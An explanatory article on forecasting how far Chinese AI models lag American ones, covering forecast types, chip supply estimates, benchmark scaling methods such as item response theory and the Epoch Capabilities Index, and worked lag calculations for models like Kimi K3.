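# Forecasting Chinese AI progress: methods, indicators and track records

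## What is being forecast, and why it is hard

Forecasting Chinese AI progress means estimating how capable AI models built in China will be, nearly always in comparison with those of a few American companies. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The frontier is the set of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. American companies have led since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in December 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind. Forecasters disagree about whether this gap will shrink, stay the same or grow. Governments want to know because they are deciding on chip sales and AI regulation, and investors want to know because they own shares in the companies.

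### Three kinds of forecast

Some forecasts concern the level a Chinese model will reach by a set date. A typical example is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024), a question on a public forecasting platform about whether a Chinese model would rank in the top three of Chatbot Arena by October 2025. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by the votes of users, who see two models' answers side by side and pick the better one. The combined estimate of the 88 forecasters was 30% when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek took third place in January 2025, which settled the question.

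Other forecasts concern parity, or when a Chinese developer will match or pass the best American one. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who headed Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company a less than 20% chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* presents Yao as the more optimistic of the two, which is fair, though Lin's estimate was for surpassing the American companies, not just catching up.

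Other forecasts cover inputs, the things developers need to build models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Epoch AI converts both totals into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

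Forecasting one of these correctly is not enough to predict the others. The poor odds Lin gave parity do not contradict DeepSeek's having reached the top three a year earlier. A forecaster could also count Huawei's chips perfectly and still not know how good the next model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, will be, because Moonshot rents the computers it trains on and prefers providers outside China.

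Some predictions combine more than one kind of forecast. In October 2026, market analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that China would lead in large language models by 2030. According to 凤凰网's *彭博行业研究：到2030年中国将在8个关键行业领先，包括AI大语言模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, they also expect that American models may keep a slim lead at the frontier, while China's skill in optimising software favours it in low-cost uses. Despite the headline, this amounts to a forecast that China will probably not pass the United States in raw capability.

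Wording can even cause a missed forecast to be scored as a hit. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, forecast in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. Its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* required first place on a broad ranking and excluded wins on narrow subtasks. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web development board. The report's scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), lists the forecast as a hit but notes that the lead was on one task board and not overall. Polymarket's betting market *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* left less room for interpretation because the Chinese model must have a higher Arena score than every other model when the market closes, and ties do not qualify. In spring 2026 traders gave that an 8% chance.

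### Terms the forecasts depend on

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers publish this file. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and adapt it, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* explains, whereas customers of a closed model can only send requests to the company's servers. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so writers often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and America. The two gaps overlap but are not the same, since OpenAI, an American company, also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast in June 2026 that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026, so a model from any country would count.

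Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks on which testers score models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares them to exams. As with an exam, a score is less reliable if the model could have seen the questions beforehand. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. Prior exposure to the public questions is one possible reason the gap between the models is wider on PortBench, though the two tests also require different skills.

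Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters often predict it because more compute has generally meant more capable models, and because it seems easier to measure than capability. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the question *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) concerns the delay between the first Western model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and the first Chinese one. That threshold is roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4.

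Export controls are American and allied rules that limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington introduced the first chip controls in October 2022 (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). A newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers Chinese companies that rent large numbers of these chips in data centres abroad. The controls restrict how much computing power Chinese developers can get, but analysts disagree about how much that slows them down.

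Distillation is training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies everywhere do it with their own models. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, alleged that Chinese developers were doing it with American models without permission. Beijing rejects the allegation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, and Moonshot attributes the strength of Kimi K3 to changes in its architecture. The dispute matters for forecasting because, if Chinese progress depends partly on access to American models, it will slow when the Americans get better at blocking that access.

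### The developers and their releases

Five Chinese developers come up repeatedly. DeepSeek names its models after itself. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes GLM. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, which a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst considers the front-runner among Chinese AI apps in making money. These developers are usually compared with the American companies OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude, with versions such as Opus and Fable) and Google (Gemini). The companies differ greatly in size. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian puts DeepSeek's staff at the end of 2025 at a twentieth of Anthropic's.

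OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it became the model against which others were measured in that period, as the Metaculus question shows. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.2% for OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. R1's low cost unsettled stock markets around the world.

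Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro became the best Chinese model CAISI had tested. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and it drew praise in Silicon Valley for its work as an agent, meaning a model that plans and carries out many steps by itself.

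Kimi K3 drew the most attention. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, and at 2.8 trillion parameters it was by far the largest open-weight model up to then. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026 and in late November was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks.

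### Who makes the forecasts

Research groups such as Epoch AI publish their methods along with their estimates. Government testers, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, mostly measure existing models, but other people use their measurements to make forecasts. Think tanks make forecasts to address policy questions, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) does in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

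Analysts who write for investors watch both the models and the supply chain. They include Bloomberg Intelligence and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast how soon Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer could make enough of the silicon for Ascend chips. Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many people, and on Polymarket those people bet money. The labs' own staff know the most about what is coming but say little of it in public. When they do speak, as Lin and Yao did, they usually give a number without their reasoning.

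### Why it is hard

Forecasters have little data. Only a few Chinese companies compete for the top place, and Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A trend fitted to the best Chinese models therefore has few data points, and one strong or late release can change it. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and did not. Moonshot's Kimi K4 may slip to around the middle of 2027 if the company loses its computers abroad. Anyone forecasting the first half of 2027 has to predict release dates that the companies themselves seem unsure of.

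We know of those two delays only because people inside or close to the companies spoke anonymously to Reuters, whose report The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Much of the information in this field comes from similar sources. Chip supply is especially uncertain. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and estimates that about 510,000 of them, a third, depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and nobody publishes statistics on smuggling.

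Chip figures are also hard to compare because some count dies and others count chips. The Japan Times (2025) reported, again from unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the main Ascend chips contain two, so the plan amounted to roughly 800,000 chips. That is about half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million, although the die count makes the two figures look similar.

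Companies may also keep their best models secret, and public rankings leave out models that nobody outside the company has tested. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that Chinese developers may well have very good private models. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it. American labs hold models back as well, so comparisons of public models leave out unreleased ones from both countries.

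A forecast's target can also move. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 to ninth in September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models. A forecast with a fixed target is therefore much safer than one with a relative target. Metaculus also asked when a Chinese model would beat GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and that score is fixed. A forecast of parity with the moving frontier combines two forecasts, one for each country, and an error in either makes it wrong.

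The way progress is measured can also change. Artificial Analysis changed its method in autumn 2026 and added tests on which Chinese models did somewhat worse, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The Chinese models' standing fell partly because of that change and partly because of new American models.

As a result, opinion swings sharply. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence found the gap in scores on one benchmark at a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware was describing Chinese labs as in danger of falling further behind. Qian, writing in December, argues that the measurements had shown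 China behind all along and that only the mood had changed. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow in July.

Finally, many of the people who make or repeat forecasts have a stake in them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows, and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Qian reports hearing a similar case for tighter export controls from several people in Washington. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, instead concluded from Kimi K3 that America must avoid heavy regulation. Qian has a position too. She thinks exaggerated fears of China are now used against any attempt to regulate the pace of AI. The press can also have a stake. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning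 Post, belongs to Alibaba, as the article discloses.

A forecast can still be right when the forecaster has a stake in the answer. The Council on Foreign Relations piece argues for keeping export controls and forecasts that the best American chips will be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is about 17.5. This agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but it is weaker support for the forecast itself, because both estimates rely on Huawei's and Nvidia's announced product plans, and either company may miss them.

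## How a gap in capability is turned into months

Analysts have to infer a lag in months from test scores, and two scores such as 44% and 78% do not show how long ago the stronger side was at 44%. They therefore put the models on a single scale of capability, then use release dates to convert a distance on that scale into time. Both steps leave enough room for choice that one analyst's figures for Kimi K3 ranged from little more than one month to six.

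### Putting models on one scale

A plain average of test scores does not work for long, because most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years (Ho, Denain and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). The best models then get nearly everything right, and testers move on to harder tasks, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no informative test in common. Examiners face a similar problem when two classes sit different exams. They solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

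CAISI uses the simplest version, which statisticians call the one-parameter logistic model:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma), defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100% as θ rises further above δ and 0% as θ falls further below it.

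This formula makes ratings easy to compare. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), so if one model's θ is higher than another's, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI estimates θ and δ from a large table of which models solved which tasks, by finding the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the table. A task that only strong models solve is rated as difficult, and a model that solves such tasks is rated as capable. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, provided that results from enough other models link those tests.

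Choosing and weighting the benchmarks still requires human judgement. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used 15 benchmarks in its fit, none of which tested abstract reasoning. Ratings from the two evaluations are therefore not strictly comparable.

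The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is Epoch AI's single capability score, and it comes from the method of Ho and colleagues. Its inputs are average scores on whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. It also needs one more number for each benchmark, the slope:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, α (alpha), sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. When a model improves from an ECI of 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

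The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. According to the essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard separates models very well if their ability is near that difficulty, and hardly at all otherwise. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty covers a wider range of models, but only a few questions suit any given model, so the results are noisier. CAISI does not need a slope because it works with single tasks, each with its own difficulty.

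Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together and publishes a 90% interval around each model's ECI. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% contain little information. The fit does not use release dates or training compute. This matters for measuring a lag, because a scale that assumed steady progress over time could not be used as evidence of steady progress.

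The units of the ECI are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every C and every D would not change any predicted score, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. All other scores are relative to those two and can shift whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 159.4 in a table that Epoch AI compiled in late May 2026, and 161.7 in a later one. An analyst who takes the Chinese model's score from one table and the American model's from the other can change the estimated gap by a couple of months without noticing.

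A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. A Chinese model can therefore be level with the leaders in programming and still be months behind on the ECI. Even so, the single number predicted scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

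### What a difference in ratings means

CAISI multiplies its θ values so that every 400 points stand for a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task, the convention that chess players know from Elo ratings. In May 2026 it rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The difference of 460 points corresponds to an odds ratio of

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time. GPT-5.5's expected success rate is 61% on a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, and 99% on an easier task that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time. Analysts avoid subtracting one percentage from another because the same 460-point gap can appear as a difference of 51 percentage points or 9, depending on the task.

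Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true difference probably lies between 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio between 11 and 18.

The benchmark averages imply odds ratios much smaller than 14 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified and DeepSeek scored 74%, an odds ratio of 1.5. On PortBench they scored 78% and 44%, an odds ratio of 4.5. This is partly because every benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and very hard ones that neither does, which shrinks the difference in the averages. The rest of the discrepancy may arise because the gap between the models varies by skill, which a single θ cannot represent.

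### Weights set by hand, and users' votes

The Artificial Analysis index is simpler. It is a weighted average of scores on benchmarks the company chooses, and lies between 0 and 100. Artificial Analysis (2026) published all the weights for the June 2026 version. The largest was 20%, for GDPval-AA, a test of office work that models carry out as agents. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, had a weight of 12%, and GPQA had 6%. Tests of agents and programming made up 58% of the total. Ten more points on GDPval-AA therefore raised a model's index by two points, and ten more on GPQA raised it by 0.6, however hard those points were to gain.

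scaling01, the blogger who analysed Kimi K3 in July, objects to this for two reasons. Somebody has to pick the weights, and the average ignores how difficult each benchmark is. He reads the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and not of general capability. The company defends it as the most useful summary available for comparing language models. Its current version, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

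The objection about weights also applies to the other scales, though less strongly. CAISI decides that mathematics counts as much as cyber. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much in their fit. In the ECI, however, a benchmark's effect on a model's score also depends on the data, and everyone can see which benchmarks no longer separate the best models.

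An index with a ceiling of 100 causes another difficulty, because measured progress has to slow as scores near the top. A straight line fitted to such scores will eventually pass 100. Analysts therefore either fit an S-shaped curve or first apply the logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. The logit, which is the inverse of the logistic function, stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 80 to 90 becomes twice as long a step as going from 50 to 60. When scaling01 used Artificial Analysis scores to predict ECI scores, applying the logit first cut the average error by 37%.

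Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory to compare models released years apart.

Arena's ratings come from users' votes between pairs of models, not from tasks of known difficulty. In the standard Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests. A rating therefore shows how often users prefer a model, which depends on what those users ask and like. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the ECI leaves out ratings of this kind, including Arena's web development board, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Votes can still show a gap over time. Tunguz (2026), an investor, plots the best open-weight and closed models on Arena from 2023 onwards. The vertical distance on such a chart is in rating points, though, and still has to be converted into months.

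### Three ways to get months

Uneven progress makes it harder to convert a gap in capability into months. Developers release models every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model almost never has exactly the same score as an earlier American one.

The most direct method is to find the American models that score just above and just below the Chinese one, and count the months from each one's release to the Chinese model's. The higher-scoring American model gives the shorter lag. The Americans reached the Chinese model's level at some point between their two releases, so the true lag should lie between the two figures. An analyst can interpolate according to which American score is closer to the Chinese one.

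Many published lags use only one side of this bracket. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back to the earliest closed model with an equal or higher Artificial Analysis score. For GLM-5.2, that was GPT-5.4, which gives a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI named GPT-5.2, from December 2025, as the American model closest to GLM-5.2 in capability on its own scale. That gives a lag of six months.

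Analysts also have to decide what counts as a match. For each day, Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last date when the leading American model was no better. Two models count as equal if their scores are within one ECI point. GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 in April 2026, so the frontier was rising by about 1.1 points a month. The one-point allowance therefore equals nearly a month of progress.

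Epoch AI used a rule more generous to the follower when it compared open-weight and closed models. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of them. By that rule, open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. If the open model's central estimate had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap in ECI points was 8, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. All these figures describe the same models on the same scale. The four-month figure measures the time back to a closed model that was not clearly better than the open one, which is a weaker condition than most readers would assume.

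The size of the lag also depends on the day it is measured. HeadTopics' Japanese news summary *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports an analysis by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, that uses the Progress Index and counts from the day a model's weights became public. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. A lag grows daily until the follower releases something better. If a developer released a model every six months, each three months behind on release, it would be six months behind on average. Release-day figures are therefore lower than Epoch AI's daily averages, and comparing the two directly is a mistake.

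A different approach is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. With straight lines, the calculation is short:

lag = (American level today − Chinese level today) / American points gained per month

If American models gain 1.1 points a month, a gap of 7 points equals 6.4 months. CAISI draws a straight line through each country's frontier models, which it defines as those more capable than any earlier model from that country. It starts with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model at the frontier. Each line is based on few models, and a band around it shows which other straight lines the data would also allow. In May, CAISI estimated that the American line was about eight months ahead.

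Trend lines use all the data, so one lucky release or late launch matters less, and they can show whether the gap is growing. scaling01 prefers them for these reasons. But the estimated lag depends on the shape of the curve and the starting date, and a real break in the trend stays hidden while only one or two models lie beyond it. If Kimi K3 had changed the pace of Chinese progress, a trend fitted mostly to older models would have overstated the lag.

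The vertical axis can also show task length instead of an index. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to those task lengths and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

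The remaining method measures the delay between models on a single benchmark, so it needs no common scale. An analyst sets thresholds on the benchmark, for example at every five percentage points, and counts the days between a leader's model first passing a threshold and a follower's model first doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to pass several thresholds. DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later. Raschka's figure for R1 on the Progress Index is also 130 days, so at least in this case the choice of method made no difference.

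Each benchmark gives several estimates of the lag, one for each score threshold, and an analyst can average over many benchmarks or compare groups of them, such as public and private tests. A strong model may pass five thresholds on one benchmark in a single day. The five estimates then compare the same pair of models and should count as one. If nobody ran the benchmark on the Chinese model that would have passed a threshold first, a later model gets the credit and the estimated lag is too long. Someone therefore has to check each threshold and discard the doubtful ones, so the method requires some judgment.

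### Kimi K3 as a worked case

Within days of Kimi K3's announcement on 16 July 2026, scaling01 had calculated its lag. Epoch AI had not yet published the ECI score he needed, so he first converted the model's Artificial Analysis index score, which gave an ECI of 158.3. While he was writing, Epoch AI's first test results came out. He combined them with scores from Moonshot to calculate the ECI directly and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Kimi K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which was one reason to expect a lower figure.

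On the ECI scores he used, Kimi K3 ranked only just above OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and below its GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February, 161 days (5.3 months) before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March, 133 days (4.4 months) before it. Because Kimi K3 scored so close to GPT-5.3 Codex, interpolating between the two OpenAI models also gives a gap of 5.3 months. The two countries' trend lines were 6.1 months apart.

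On the Artificial Analysis index, the bracket was 1.2 to 1.6 months. These figures match the launch dates of two Anthropic models. Claude Fable 5 launched 37 days before Kimi K3, and Claude Opus 4.8 launched 49 days before it. The trend lines on that index, which scaling01 drew as S-shaped curves, were 2.9 months apart.

| Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, July 2026 | ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
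|---|---|---|
| Nearest American models above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Interpolated between them | 5.3 months | 1.5 months |
| Distance between trend lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |

On both scales, the trend lines give a longer lag than the nearest models do, as one would expect from a release that was better than the Chinese trend. The release could be a break in the trend or an outlier, and scaling01 leaves that open until later Chinese models are available. The choice of scale matters more than the choice of method. Switching from the nearest models to trend lines adds about a month, while switching from Artificial Analysis to the ECI adds more than three. Hand-set weights cannot fully explain the difference between scales, because the Progress Index relies on item response theory, as the ECI does, and Raschka's figure for Kimi K3 on it is 95 days, or 3.1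 months.

The bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months is less precise than it looks because it treats Kimi K3's score as exact. In Epoch AI's table from late May, a model at the bottom of Kimi K3's interval would be about level with GPT-5.2, which came out 7.1 months before Kimi K3. A model at the top would be level with GPT-5.5, which came out 2.8 months before. A reasonable statement of the ECI result is therefore about five months, give or take two. The same table puts GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9, slightly above Kimi K3 instead of slightly below. That change of less than half a point would have moved the shorter end of the bracket from 4.4 to 5.3 months.

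scaling01 thinks that even his ECI figures are too low, partly because they take no account of how large or expensive a model is to run, and partly because American companies spend longer on safety testing before a release. He suggests that the testing could add another month. These are reasons to think that the developers are further apart than their public models, which none of the three methods can measure.

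### Looking back and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking. They use known facts to measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Most people mean this second lag when they ask how far behind China is, and it has to be forecast.

The backward-looking lag equals the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. If the gap is 7 points and the leader took six months to gain the last 7, the backward-looking lag is six months. A follower that gains 10 points a year needs 8.4 months to close that gap, and one that gains 20 points a year needs 4.2. Anyone who quotes a backward-looking lag as the time until China catches up with today's American models is assuming, usually without saying so,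 that Chinese models will improve as fast as American ones did.

In actual estimates, the forward-looking lag can be shorter or longer than the backward-looking one. Mozilla calculates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months is backward-looking, the gap is 0.8 of a doubling, which open models would cover in about 3.1 months. On the ECI, Chinese models improve more slowly than American ones, and scaling01's country trend lines give a forward-looking lag of 11 months, compared with a backward-looking lag of 6.1 months.

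His forward-looking target was Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and whose ECI he put at about 161. Mythos Preview had no effect on Kimi K3's backward-looking bracket, because Kimi K3 was far below it and the nearest American models stayed the same. A large American advance can thus leave the backward-looking lag unchanged for months, until Chinese models reach the levels that American ones skipped. yaroslavvb gives a similar warning about the 3.4-month lag for GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when Claude Fable 5 had 60.

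Threshold clocks raise the same issue less obviously. DeepSeek R1 came 4.3 months after o1-preview, but an analyst who plots that gap has to choose a date for it. Plotting it at September 2024, when o1-preview was released, shows how long the leader's newest achievement would go unmatched, while plotting it at January 2025, when R1 was released, shows how old the achievements were that the follower was then matching.

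### Clocks still running, and lucky scores

Dating each gap by the leader's release makes the most recent gaps look too short. If American models passed one new threshold every month, and Chinese models took 4 months to reach half of the thresholds and 12 months to reach the others, the true average gap would be 8 months. But of the thresholds that American models passed between 5 and 11 months ago, Chinese models would have reached only the ones that take 4 months. Averaging only the gaps that have closed would give 4 months for that period, and a chart of this average would wrongly show China suddenly catching up.

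When Epoch AI compared US and Chinese models up to December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed the ECI of OpenAI's o3, from April of that year. The lag behind o3 had already lasted eight months. An analyst who averaged only completed lags would have left it out because the Chinese models were taking so long to catch up.

Dating the gaps by the follower's release avoids the problem. In the imaginary case, Chinese models would in a typical stretch of months close some gaps that are 4 months old and some that are 12 months old, giving the correct average of 8. Today's figure is then comparable with the figure for a year ago, which is why careful analysts prefer this method for plotting a trend. However, it leaves out thresholds that no Chinese model has reached. Analysts can include them by using a method from medical statistics, which counts a patient who is still alive at the end of a study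 as having survived at least that long. Similarly, a threshold that was first reached eight months ago, and that no Chinese model has reached yet, counts as a lag of at least eight months.

Chance also affects the measured lag. Scores vary from run to run and with the choice of questions, so the first model to pass a threshold is often one with a somewhat lucky score. The American side has more chances at a lucky score, because benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones and most of the leading closed models are American. Suppose that four American models are equally good, and that random error moves each score by about 2 ECI points. The best of the four scores will on average be about 2 points too high. At 1.1 points a month, the Americans appear to have reached that level almost two months early. A single Chinese model of the same quality will on average get an accurate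 score, so the measured lag is nearly two months too long.

Epoch AI's allowances for near matches have the opposite effect, because they count a follower as equal while its score is still slightly lower. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel exactly. Running every model several times reduces the errors, and fitted trend lines depend less on any one lucky score, although a line fitted only to each country's record-holders is still partly affected by luck in their scores.

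## How the lag has changed since 2023

The best Chinese models were about 14 months behind the best American ones in spring 2024 and about four months behind by early 2025. Most estimates since then range from three to eight months, and they vary more between testers than over time. Several changes in the lag that made news in 2026 were smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

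The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which compared the best Chinese and American models on the ECI for each day from 2023 to December 2025. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

The maximum lag, 14 months, comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, which Epoch AI counts as a match because the difference is within the noise. The 14-month figure is approximate because GPT-4's 90% interval is about 12 points wide, so slightly different scores could have moved the date of the match by months. But the lag in 2023 was certainly long. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, from September of that year, scored 112, and the top of its interval was below the bottom of GPT-4's.

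Open models' lag behind closed models was very different from Chinese models' lag behind American ones in those years, because some of the best open-weight models were American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so open models had no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June, was only about as good as GPT-4. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, compared with seven months for Chinese models, partly because the open-model comparison used a more lenient rule for near matches.

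The lag fell to about four months with the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time. Before R1, the most prominent open models were Meta's, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) notes, and afterwards the best were mostly Chinese. The open-closed lag is therefore a fair proxy for the Chinese-American lag from 2025 on.

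The lag's fall from 14 months to about four is much larger than the measurement error. Changing the counting rule can move Epoch AI's estimate of the lag by only two or three months.

### The rest of 2025

In July 2025 Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3 on the ECI, slightly more than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was four months older. Chinese models did not improve on that score for the rest of the year. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. Over the same months the American frontier rose from 147.4 (xAI's Grok 4) to 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro).

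The gap therefore grew from about two points, which is within the error of the scores, to almost nine. The 90% intervals of Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking are more than four points apart, so the American models did pull away in the second half of 2025.

It is much harder to say how this affected the lag in months. At the end of the year, the lag was eight months, measured against o3, which came out in April. When Epoch AI refitted the index in May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose to 146.5, while o3 was at 147.3 and Grok 4 at 147.4. Both American scores were now within Epoch AI's one-point allowance, so DeepSeek-V3.2 counted as having caught up with Grok 4, which put the lag at less than five months. Small revisions to the scores had shortened the lag by about three months.

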